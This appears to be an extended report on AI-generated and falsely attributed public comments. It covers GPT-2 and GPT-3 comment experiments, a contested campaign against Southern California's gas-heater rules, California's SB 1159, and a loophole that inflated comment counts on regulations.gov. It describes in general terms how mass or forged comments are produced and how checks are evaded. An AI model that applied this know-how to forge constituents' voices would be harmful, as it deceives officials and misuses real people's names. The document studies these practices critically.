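Since readers could not pick out the comments, Weiss looked for ways to stop a program from filing them. He recommended CAPTCHAs as the quickest step, though he conceded that programs eventually get past them and that people with some disabilities struggle with them. A site could also send a code to each commenter's phone or email address, which would leave a trail for investigators but make it harder to comment anonymously. He opposed criminal penalties because he thought they would frighten off researchers and do little to deter people who had almost no chance of being caught.

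Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who edits Technology Science, told the Harvard Gazette in early 2020 that several groups within the federal government, which she didn't name, were making changes because of his work. By June 2021, Regulations.gov had tools to check that a commenter was human. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation the Administrative Conference issued that month, advised agencies with their own sites to consider using such tools. They make it harder to file a thousand comments by program, but they don't stop a person from pasting in a model-written comment by hand, or establish who that person is.

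Some specialists in administrative law were less worried. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the Administrative Law Review, argues that such comments were not a crisis for regulation and reports no known evidence of widespread substantive harm. Weiss's results are compatible with this view, because he showed that model-written comments could get into a docket but did not test whether they could sway anyone. However, the article draws on interviews with agency staff in 2020, when few people outside the AI field had used a language model, so it is weak evidence about what has happened since.

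Weiss could not have measured whether his comments influenced any decision on Idaho's plan, because he withdrew them to prevent that. The state never got approval for the plan, according to Dailyfly's *Idaho House Republicans Pass Bill for Medicaid Work Requirements, Managed Care*, a report on the state's renewed attempt in 2025. In 2026 CMS still listed the 2019 application as pending.

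## A field experiment with AI-written letters to state legislators

Weiss withdrew his Idaho comments before they could affect a decision, so his experiment couldn't show how officials would have treated them. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested machine-written letters on officials who didn't know they were part of an experiment. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails on political issues to more than 7,100 state legislators. Students wrote half, and GPT-3, the successor to the model Weiss used, wrote the rest. Legislators' offices answered 17.3 per cent of the students' emails and 15.4 per cent of GPT-3's.

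The study appeared in *New Media & Society* in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It is good evidence that offices treated GPT-3's letters almost the same as the students' letters, but much weaker evidence of what anyone in those offices believed about who wrote them. Several commentators still took it as proof that politicians can't tell a machine from a constituent.

### How they made and sent the letters

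Undergraduates associated with the student-run Cornell Political Union drafted emails arguing for the left-wing or right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* that Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3 on 12 letters, one for each side of each issue, and had it write 100 new letters for each, or 1,200 in all. A year earlier, Weiss had needed 23,472 pieces of text to get GPT-2 to write usable comments on a single subject.

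The prompts could be very short. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner's own summary of the study, published by Brookings, quotes one that asked only for "a right-wing letter on gun control". GPT-3's answer began by thanking the legislator for his or her work "in this time of national turmoil" and went on to the pandemic and the Second Amendment.

Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how the researchers sent the letters. They made up senders by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. They also phoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how many emails arrived each week, so that the experiment wouldn't look like spam. A program then emailed each legislator every other day, about five times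 in total, with a random mix of authors and political positions.

*There Probably Needs to Be a Law* (Erickson, 2023) misreports this design. It gives the correct number of messages but says that AI generated all of them and that students copied some out by hand. In fact, students composed half of the messages, and all of them were emails. The error matters because the student emails were the comparison group. Without them, we could not interpret a reply rate of 15.4 per cent, since legislators leave most of their mail unanswered anyway.

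A former congressman's article in The New Republic, *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, prints the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3. It mistakenly swaps the labels given by Kreps and Kriner, attributing the letter about national turmoil to the student instead of GPT-3.

### Why they counted replies

Asking legislators to guess who had written each letter would have given away the experiment, so Kreps and Kriner counted replies instead. Political scientists had used the same method in earlier studies of discrimination. They emailed legislators under names that suggested different ethnic or religious backgrounds, and treated a lower reply rate for one group as evidence of bias.

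Kreps and Kriner used the reply rate as a proxy for whether an office treated a letter as coming from a real constituent. Offices have limited time, so a reply means that someone decided the writer or the issue deserved some of it. Kreps and Kriner assumed that a busy legislator would ignore a message that was obviously robotic or made no sense, and would give priority to real constituents. They assigned letters to offices at random, so neither set should have gone to more responsive legislators. If the offices still answered fewer of GPT-3's letters, something in the text had probably put them off.

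The students weren't constituents either, however. They were at a university in New York and had been asked to write letters for legislators all over the country. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of letter from fictitious constituents, and the 17.3 per cent is not the reply rate for genuine letters from the district, which may well be higher.

### The results, overall and by issue

Overall, GPT-3's letters got about 11 per cent fewer replies than the students' letters, a gap of 1.9 percentage points in the reply rate. If each half contained about 16,200 emails, offices sent roughly 2,800 replies to the students' letters and 2,500 to GPT-3's. Blackwood reports that the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

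The gap varied by issue. On gun control and health, the reply rates were almost identical. On education, offices answered GPT-3's letters more often than the students', though the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they answered GPT-3's letters less often, by up to about four percentage points.

The result for education, or for any other single issue, may be noise. If the emails were split equally among the six issues, each comparison rests on about 5,400 of them, few enough that chance can easily shift the gap by two percentage points in either direction. The "virtually identical" rates on guns and health are therefore compatible with a small real disadvantage or advantage for GPT-3.

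### What a reply does and doesn't show

A reply doesn't show that anyone considered who wrote the letter. Some offices acknowledge all email automatically, and sending a prepared answer takes little thought. If the count included automatic replies, staff who chose which letters to answer may have favoured the students' letters more than the headline figures suggest. For example, if a tenth of offices acknowledged everything, the rest would have answered about 8.1 per cent of the students' letters and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. GPT-3's reply rate in those offices would then be about a quarter lower than the students', instead of a ninth lower.

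Replies may become a worse measure as offices automate more of their mail, because sending a reply takes even less thought when a model drafts it. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), including Kreps, had 120 people play legislative staff and answer constituents' emails using suggestions from a language model.

Offices may also answer letters they find suspicious. One GPT-3 letter on gun control began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." The legislator wrote back "Hello Rebecca, I am confused", asked whether that was really the name, and requested a meeting. He or she had noticed the problem, but the reply still counted in GPT-3's favour. (The mistake may not even have been GPT-3's, since the researchers took the senders' names from lists.)

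A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the share of GPT-3's letters that offices recognised as machine-written, and *k* the rate at which they answered those letters, as a fraction of the rate for other letters. Leaving aside student letters that offices wrongly suspected, the gap in percentage points is

gap = 17.3 × *d* × (1 − *k*)

If offices never answered a letter they recognised as AI-written, a gap of 1.9 points means they recognised about 11 per cent of GPT-3's letters. If they answered such letters half as often as others, they recognised 22 per cent, and if four-fifths as often, 55 per cent. The gap is therefore consistent with offices recognising few of the letters, or recognising more than half but usually treating them like any other letter.

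The gap could also have nothing to do with authorship. An office might skip a dull or vague letter even if a student had written it.

Some replies are better evidence than others that someone read the letter. GPT-3 wrote one letter as a 15-year-old girl whose friend had had an abortion. A legislator thanked "Margaret" for supporting access to reproductive health care, so someone had evidently read the letter and believed it was genuine. But even this reply doesn't show that the letter had any influence. Kreps and Kriner didn't measure whether offices added the letters to their tallies or whether any legislator changed position.

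### What gave the letters away

After the experiment, several legislators explained what had made them suspicious of the letters. The most common complaint was that letters didn't identify the writer as a local constituent. Some legislators represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name was enough to raise suspicion. Others were suspicious of the style. One, from a less affluent district, told the researchers that his constituents "write like they talk", and that he had dismissed the more formal letters as spam or as mail from outside the district.

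The legislators gave these explanations after learning about the deception, when it is easy to remember having been suspicious. Two of the clues, the missing local detail and the unfamiliar names, would also have exposed the students' letters, because they are signs of an outsider, whether or not the outsider uses a language model.

They are also fairly easy to fix. John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, told Gothamist that a malicious sender could take names from a voter or marketing database, which would defeat a check against the voter roll. A current model can add the name of a local school or write more casually if the prompt asks for it. Kreps and Kriner expected local clues to be less useful to members of Congress, who represent far more people than most state legislators do.

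### Can people recognise AI-written text?

The reply rates can't show whether staff recognised the letters as AI-written, so studies that ask readers directly are useful. Kreps (2023) wrote in *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, her slides for a White House advisory council, that "people cannot discern the difference" for any type of text. Most later research supports this for ordinary readers, but not for all readers.

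Short self-descriptions may be the closest match to constituents' letters. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to distinguish AI-written self-descriptions from human ones. They were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Readers also tend to assume that a person wrote the text. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite a study in which readers correctly identified 67 per cent of human texts but only 32 per cent of AI texts, nearly the same split as in Weiss's Idaho test.

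In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated content generally clustered around chance. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above it. This count somewhat understates readers' accuracy, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers, and some studies had very few. In one, two assessors of applications to a physiotherapy course identified 97 and 99 per cent of the AI-written personal statements, but with only two readers, even these scores didn't count as clearly above chance.

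In one small study in the review, 21 participants held text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. They identified their partner correctly 85 per cent of the time when the researchers had warned them that it might be a chatbot, compared with 52 per cent without a warning. Nobody had warned the legislators in 2020, when few people had heard of GPT-3. Staff today know that a letter might come from a chatbot, and may read it differently.

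*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), the largest recent study, reports that 1,054 readers couldn't distinguish machine-written news from human-written news. This result is less informative than it looks, because about 98 per cent of the texts came from machines, which leaves very little human writing for comparison. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports 2,318 judgments in total, but it also says that each reader judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000.

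Practice with language models seems to make people much better at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by AI, as half of them were. Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, they labelled 57 per cent of the AI articles as AI, but also 52 per cent of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The other five, who used language models for writing all the time, correctly identified 93 per cent of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the human ones. Over 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once.

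The experienced readers looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings, and words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant". The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone. They still rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

Five people are a very small sample, and Russell and colleagues chose them carefully. After one frequent user did almost perfectly, they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The readers also knew what they were looking for and had whole articles to work with, rather than a few paragraphs about school funding. One of the five caught only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-pro, then a newer model, and none of those it wrote when the researchers prompted it to sound more human. Models have improved a great deal since then.

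Feedback also helps people detect AI-written text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who learned after each pair whether they had been right became more accurate, while those who didn't made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Legislators' staff usually don't find out which letters AI wrote, so their confidence that they can spot them is weak evidence that they can.

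An office could also use software to detect AI-written letters, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that current language models very rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. But neither software nor a skilled reader can determine whether the sender lives in the district and means what the letter says. An office can check this by calling the supposed sender, as the legislators in South Carolina and Texas found.

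### The ethics of writing to officials as invented people

Kreps and Kriner deceived thousands of officials without their consent. The usual defence is that the research would not work otherwise, and the chatbot study with 21 participants suggests that people do read more suspiciously when they expect a machine. The university gave the design an extra review because of the deception. The New Republic says that all the legislators received an explanation at the end, but Gothamist says that the researchers contacted some of them.

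The experiment took little time from each office, but reading all the emails would have taken about 540 hours at one minute each, and offices also sent some 5,300 replies, in a year when many constituents needed help with the pandemic. Some letters may also have entered the tallies that staff pass to legislators. Weiss could give CMS a list of his comments before it made a decision, but an explanation at the end of a study comes too late to correct a tally that a legislator has already seen. The damage was probably small, since each legislator got only about five emails, with a random mix of positions.

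The experiment can also harm real constituents. Kreps and Kriner warn that language models will give officials reason to distrust their mail, and officials who learn that researchers have sent them fictitious letters have another reason to distrust it.

### Since 2020

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment on officials with a current model. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) starts from the original finding and plans to study how generative AI affects political attitudes, communication and behaviour. The best direct evidence on officials therefore still comes from a six-year-old model and from offices that had no reason to suspect that AI had written the letters. Better models should make the letters harder to recognise, while greater suspicion should make offices less willing to answer them,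 and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Some officials have become suspicious. Writing as an elected representative in *arguing with the machine*, McCabe says he will keep answering serious questions but won't treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine contact with constituents. He asks people for their actual thoughts in their own words. That rule would exclude a good deal of astroturfing, but it might also exclude Ray, the retired truck driver who gave a language model his own notes and signed a letter he agreed with.

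## The campaign against gas appliance rules in Southern California

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for greater Los Angeles voted on two rules meant to shift homes from gas heaters to electric ones. Most items on its agenda attract only a handful of comments, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* revealed this in February 2026, and politicians and campaigners then began to describe the emails as AI-generated. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says AI did not write them. Nobody outside the company has published evidence that shows whether he is right. Whether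 the people named on the emails had agreed to send them matters more than whether AI wrote them, and it is also unclear how many had.

### What the rules would have done

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in four counties. Its staff propose rules, and a board of 13 votes on them. Many board members are local politicians, such as county supervisors, who also answer to voters in their own areas. Many angry letters may therefore influence them more than they would influence officials at a federal agency.

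Rule 1111 covered furnaces and Rule 1121 covered water heaters. The gas versions of both emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules set targets for electric models to reach 30 per cent of manufacturers' heater sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold, although Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* says the fee applied only to sales above the permitted share.

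The rules would have affected about 10 million appliances, mostly in houses and apartments. The district expected the rules eventually to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by six tons a day, and to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. Households could still have bought gas heaters, but manufacturers would probably have raised prices to cover the fees.

Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the email campaign, described the rules differently in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections from August 2025. He said they covered heaters and air conditioners and would have forced new buildings to go all-electric. The district amended its proposal during the campaign, so he may partly have been describing an earlier version.

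### How the campaign collected its emails

An advocacy platform is a commercial service that recruits people to contact officials and sends their messages. The client, often a company, a trade association or a consultant, chooses the officials and the argument. The platform contacts people who seem likely to agree and directs them to a web page with a draft message. In an honest campaign, each person reads the draft, changes it if she wants to, and decides whether to send it.

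Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters very quickly". Clevinger said CiviClick had approached more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates" and had generated more than 20,000 messages. If so, at most about four per cent of them sent a message. CiviClick would have had no need to approach so many people if it had simply invented the senders, but Clevinger's account is the only evidence that it approached them.

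The total of 20,000 emails may also overstate the number of people who wrote. Klink ran two rounds, because the district amended the rules halfway through and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. He says the second round brought in three times as many emails as the first. If the total covers both rounds, anyone who wrote in both is counted twice, and about 5,000 of the emails were about a proposal that the board never voted on.

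According to Klink, CiviClick guaranteed its results in advance and met its targets early in both rounds. Such a guarantee gives a company a reason to deliver the promised number even if too few people agree to write. In 2017, the broadband industry's contractors made up for such a shortage by copying names they already had. There is no proof that CiviClick did the same, but the guarantee and the 2017 case are reasons to check.

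Nobody has disclosed who paid for the campaign or what it cost, and Klink did not answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about the money. Klink runs his own firm and is also a partner at California Strategies, one of the state's largest lobbying firms. California Strategies' clients include Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), a public opponent of the rules. That makes SoCalGas an obvious possible funder, but California Strategies has more than 100 clients, including a landlords' association that might also have objected to more expensive heaters.

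### Whether AI wrote them

CiviClick sells AI writing. Futurism quotes its advertisements for an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" messages and "unlimited subject lines and message bodies". The company did not respond when the Los Angeles Times first asked how it had used AI in this campaign.

Clevinger contacted the newspaper after it published the story. He said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though other clients were now using the tool. He also said that parts of the software used AI to help clients write descriptions for their web pages. He would not explain how CiviClick had generated the comments or found the people named on them, citing confidentiality agreements.

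Clevinger's sales claims make his denial harder to assess. In Campaigns & Elections he had said that CiviClick, unlike platforms that send standard form letters, "drove personalized 1-to-1 messages" and "individual storytelling at a uniquely granular level". If the letters did differ that much, a language model could have varied them, but so could a template or thousands of people editing a draft. Clevinger may also have been exaggerating to attract customers. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial, but he did not offer evidence that AI wrote the letters.

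Several of the emails troubled the district's staff. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Neither detail is a sign that a language model wrote the emails. The thank-you looks like a mistake in which somebody put Nastri on a mailing list of opponents. The shared address is what one would expect from a platform that sends messages on its users' behalf, but also from a forger.

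According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district also examined the emails' language patterns and metadata, such as when and from where they were sent. The district became suspicious but did not conclude that AI had written them. No outside analyst seems to have checked the emails for a shared template, the way Jeff Kao checked the net neutrality comments.

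The claim that AI wrote the emails became more definite as people repeated it. Government Technology ran an early version of the newspaper's story under a headline that called the comments "AI-Generated", although the text said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. By June 2026 a coalition of California cities and counties was telling legislators, as fact, that a consultant had used AI tools to generate 20,000 emails. The coalition's letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill that followed. The letter also says that "many" of the people the district contacted were unaware of the messages, although only three had told the district this.

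This dispute matters less than it may seem, because all 20,000 emails could be sincere even if AI wrote them, or fake even if it didn't. When clients use CiviClick's writing tool, it drafts an email from a person's answers to questions such as how a tax increase would affect her budget, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. If she reads the email and chooses to send it, she has done much the same as Ray did with his comment on truck drivers' rest breaks.

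### Five replies from 172 people

To find out whether the emails were fake, the district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people named on them and asked whether they had sent an email or authorised someone else to send it. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three of the five respondents denied sending the comments, but five people are too few to show what share of the comments were fake. Even if they were a random sample of all the senders, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. In an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's statewide air regulator, wrote that "a majority of respondents" had denied sending the comments and called them a "flood of fake comments".

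The five were not a random sample, because they chose to reply and 167 others did not. Based on the replies alone, the share of the 172 messages that were fake could be anywhere from under two per cent, if everyone who stayed silent had sent the email, to 99 per cent, if none of them had.

It is also unclear whether fake comments were more or less common among the replies than in the whole batch. People who find their names on letters they never wrote have a good reason to reply, which would make denials too common among the answers. People who did send an email may mistake a message from a government cybersecurity team for a scam and delete it. But invented people, like the student's commenters in 2017, can't reply at all. The district told Takemura that the replies did not let it draw "a definitive conclusion" about the whole batch.

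A Sierra Club campaigner then began contacting people on the list and reached four, who all said they had not sent an email. Including those who replied to the district, seven of nine people denied sending one. But the campaigner worked for a group that wanted the vote discredited, and it isn't clear how he chose whom to contact or how many people he tried.

Clevinger also suggested that the denials might come from people who had forgotten the emails. He told the Los Angeles Times that this wasn't "the kind of thing that someone would generally remember" nearly a year later. He may well be right about some of the denials, since pressing a button on a web page takes a few seconds. But if people sent the emails with so little thought that they soon forgot them, the emails were poor evidence of public anger, even if every one was authorised.

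A better check would not be very difficult. If 150 people in a random sample answered, the district could estimate the share of fakes to within about eight percentage points, leaving aside any bias from those who didn't answer. Reaching that many would probably take phone calls rather than emails, and the check would have worked better in the summer of 2025, when people's memories were fresh. In March 2026 Nastri told the board that the district was considering a "more aggressive" way of checking, but the district does not seem to have published further results.

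### Whether the emails decided the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board. Klink went further in Campaigns & Elections, saying that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". He and Clevinger were advertising their services, so they had a reason to claim credit. The rules' supporters also have a reason to call the emails decisive, because a decision based on fake letters looks illegitimate.

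The case for this claim is stronger than the case that fake comments decided the FCC's vote in 2017. If one of the seven opponents had switched sides, the board would have tied, and if two had, the rules would have passed. Evan George of UCLA, who supported the rules and watched the meeting online, writes in Legal Planet that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, a local politician from Yorba Linda, said some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

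But Rodriguez could have heard from those constituents in other ways. Takemura says SoCalGas and its allies had spent months encouraging mayors and other local officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions against the rules, and that they also spread misleading information. Klink describes the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments, about 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules. Estate agents' associations and chambers of commerce joined in. A board of local politicians would probably find a resolution from a neighbouring city council harder to ignore than a few hundred emails from strangers.

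The public meeting also included hours of testimony from both sides, and as far as George could tell, all the speakers were real. Janet Nguyen, who voted no, said the rules would penalise people by raising the price of household appliances, an objection she could have reached without the 20,000 emails. Five members voted for the rules despite the emails.

All these pressures pushed members toward a no vote at the same time, so the vote alone can't show how much each contributed. In a vote this close, several of them may each have been necessary. Isolating the effect of the emails would require knowing how members intended to vote before the emails arrived, and neither Klink nor the district has named anyone who changed sides. The emails probably made it easier to vote no, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they defeated the rules.

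After the vote, the board sent the proposals back to a committee. As of March 2026 it had not said when it would return to them.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

Two other campaigns raised the same suspicions. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI, to email the board of the regional air district about pollution rules. The Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron and other oil companies, backs the coalition, according to the Sierra Club (2026).

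The emails called for studies of the rules' social and economic effects. The air district already has to carry out such studies, as the Sierra Club noted in a release reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* (2026). The emails went directly to board members rather than into a public file. Outsiders could read them only because the Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors the utility and fossil fuel industries, obtained 85 of them through a public records request.

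Reporters from the San Francisco Chronicle then found at least ten people who said they had not sent the emails in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, provided the headline for the newspaper's article, *‘This was forged’*. If those denials are accurate and all ten people were among the 85 senders, at least ten of those emails, or about 12 per cent, were fake. The share could be higher, since other people may not have been asked or may not have answered. This is better evidence than the South Coast check produced, and it came from a much smaller batch of emails. But it does not show whether AI wrote the emails, and Takemura notes that it may not have.

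In 2025, the North Carolina campaign supported a proposal to lay 24 miles of new gas pipe beside an existing line. E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* reports that Forsyth County commissioners received hundreds of nearly identical messages. Commissioner Dan Besse became suspicious when he opened one from "sexdemon@mocospace.com". Two commissioners replied to some of the messages, and the constituents answered that they hadn't sent them.

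Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (2025) traces the campaign to CiviClick. One defence of the campaign was that constituents sent the emails themselves from a web page where they could check the draft first. But Mike Atchie, who worked for the pipeline company Williams, told the commissioners that people had opted in on the basis that they supported energy infrastructure. When pressed, he did not confirm that each person had agreed to the specific message sent, sometimes several times, from their email address.

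Atchie's answer suggests a possible explanation other than forgery or forgetfulness. Someone may tick a box to say she supports reliable energy, and a company may treat this as permission to write to officials in her name indefinitely. She would be telling the truth when she said she had never seen the email, and the company might honestly believe it had her consent. But she did not consent to that email, so the comment is fake by the definition used here. CiviClick's "database of advocates" in California might have worked this way, but Clevinger has not said how people got into it.

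The North Carolina emails also show that sending a large number of messages can backfire. The constituents' answers made the supposed support look like a trick, and the campaign reduced the goodwill toward the pipeline that it was meant to demonstrate.

### Calls for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). They made a similar request about the Bay Area campaign the next month. Twenty-two state and local politicians later wrote to Bonta and four district attorneys about both campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*.

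No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case in March, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since. An investigator with legal powers could probably settle most of the open questions quickly, because CiviClick should have records of whom it approached, what those people saw and clicked, and which software wrote the text. Outsiders can't demand these records. New York's attorney general used this kind of evidence to establish who was behind the net neutrality comments.

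The district has been looking for ways to protect itself in future. In March Nastri mentioned a secure portal for comments, and by June the district was considering a system that would require human verification for every submission. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that other agencies were also considering ways to screen out comments that AI may have written.

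Checking that a commenter is human would not have helped Anthony Clewis, because it doesn't establish who the commenter is. Emailing each commenter a link to confirm the comment, much like the codes Weiss suggested, would catch many stolen names, and the email would arrive within minutes, before people could forget whether they had commented. It would also exclude sincere commenters who never open the email. Planners quoted in Planning Magazine suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code, but a company with a database of local residents could easily supply one. Plummer worries that stricter checks will discourage real people from commenting, which would hurt groups like his that rely on them.

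### California's new law

California already had a law against deceptive bots, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as covering attempts to sell something or to influence a vote in an election, which would leave out a vote by an air-quality board. On 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its story, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill on AI and public participation. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no vote against it at any stage, and the governor signed it on 30 September. Most California laws take effect the following January, so it should apply from the start of 2027.

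The original bill mainly specified that AI systems do not count as "persons" or "members of the public" under California's laws on public records, open meetings and similar matters. The committee's staff observed that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

The committee's amendments gave the bill more substance. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a person contacted a government agency. The section with this ban sets no penalty. The law also protects people who use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't submit far more than an ordinary person would.

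Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill as it stood in June. They asked how officials would tell that AI had written a comment without questioning the commenter, who may use an alias under California's open-meetings law. The bill allows agencies to use detection tools that AI companies must provide under another California statute. But as the committee described that statute, the tools identify AI-generated audio, images and video, so they would help little with emails.

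Whether the ban applies also depends on whether AI wrote the comments, which nobody has established for the South Coast emails. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write them, the ban probably would not have covered them, even if CiviClick had used every name without permission. Prosecutors would have to rely on older laws, such as those on identity theft. If Ray and Dana had been writing to a California agency, the new law would protect Ray's right to send his AI-written comment, but it would not forbid the consultant from filing one in Dana's name, because he wrote it without AI.

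## Comment counts on regulations.gov and how agencies treat volume

In July 2026 news outlets reported that the government had received about 500,000 comments on a plan to change its rules for awarding grants. Analysts later put the true number at just over 164,000. Regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use for their dockets, let commenters state how many people they were writing for and added whatever number they entered to the total. A single comment could therefore inflate the count without the use of a language model.

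### The grant rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a comprehensive overhaul of its rules for how agencies award grants on 29 May 2026, according to *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the proposal would let political appointees decide which research the government funds.

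An earlier revision of the same rules had drawn 956 comments by its deadline, according to *The Wait Begins as Title 2 Comment Period Ends* (Ashworth, 2023). This time, scientific societies and campaigners set up tools to help people comment. The total had passed 98,900 by 9 July, according to Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments*. The total was 496,769 when the comment period closed four days later.

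Other organisations repeated the figure. The Environmental Protection Network used it in the headline of a press release, *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026), and UW–Madison's *Update regarding proposed changes to uniform guidance* (2026) said the university had joined "nearly 500,000 other individuals and entities" in commenting.

### How one comment became a million

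The error came from the comment form, which asked anyone attaching a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation and, if so, how many. This let an advocacy group upload 10,000 supporters' letters together and have the site count all of them. But the form accepted any number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total.

Haddad and Marcum (2026) describe a test of the comment count in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*. On 16 July, they submitted one comment with an attachment on a Bureau of Land Management notice about wilderness, which had received 310 comments. They claimed that the comment represented 999,999 people or organisations. The next day, the site showed more than a million comments. In 2017, the broadband industry had paid $4.2 million for about 8.5 million fake comments. Nine false claims like the one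 in the test could have added more than that to a total for free.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs regulations.gov, removed the question on 4 September. On 10 September it relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, "including unpublished". Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, worked out these dates from archived copies of the site's code. They don't know whether their test prompted the changes.

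GSA did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad also compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. The two numbers were close for most rules but very far apart for a few. The table shows some of the dockets they examined.

| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
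|---|---|---|---|
| OMB grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Numbers entered on the form |
| Bureau of Land Management notice | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the test |
| Safety order for one Airbus Canada aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, probably the form |
| Copyright Office rule on royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | Unproven, probably the form |
| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | EPA posts one copy of each form letter |

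The aircraft order is the kind of technical document that usually gets a handful of comments. Its comment period closed in November 2025, eight months before Haddad and Marcum published their test, so someone else probably entered a huge number, by accident or on purpose.

Nobody has shown who entered the large numbers on the grant proposal. Some may have been honest counts of people who signed joint letters, in which case more than 164,654 people took part. Haddad and Marcum's first estimate was too low. In July they thought the true count was close to the roughly 50,000 comments OMB had posted by then, but OMB later posted more than 100,000 others.

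The lower figure is still about 170 times the number of comments on the earlier revision. According to AIP, the news site STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina analysed the comments available in July and found that around 95 per cent opposed the proposal and 1 per cent supported it.

### A few very large dockets

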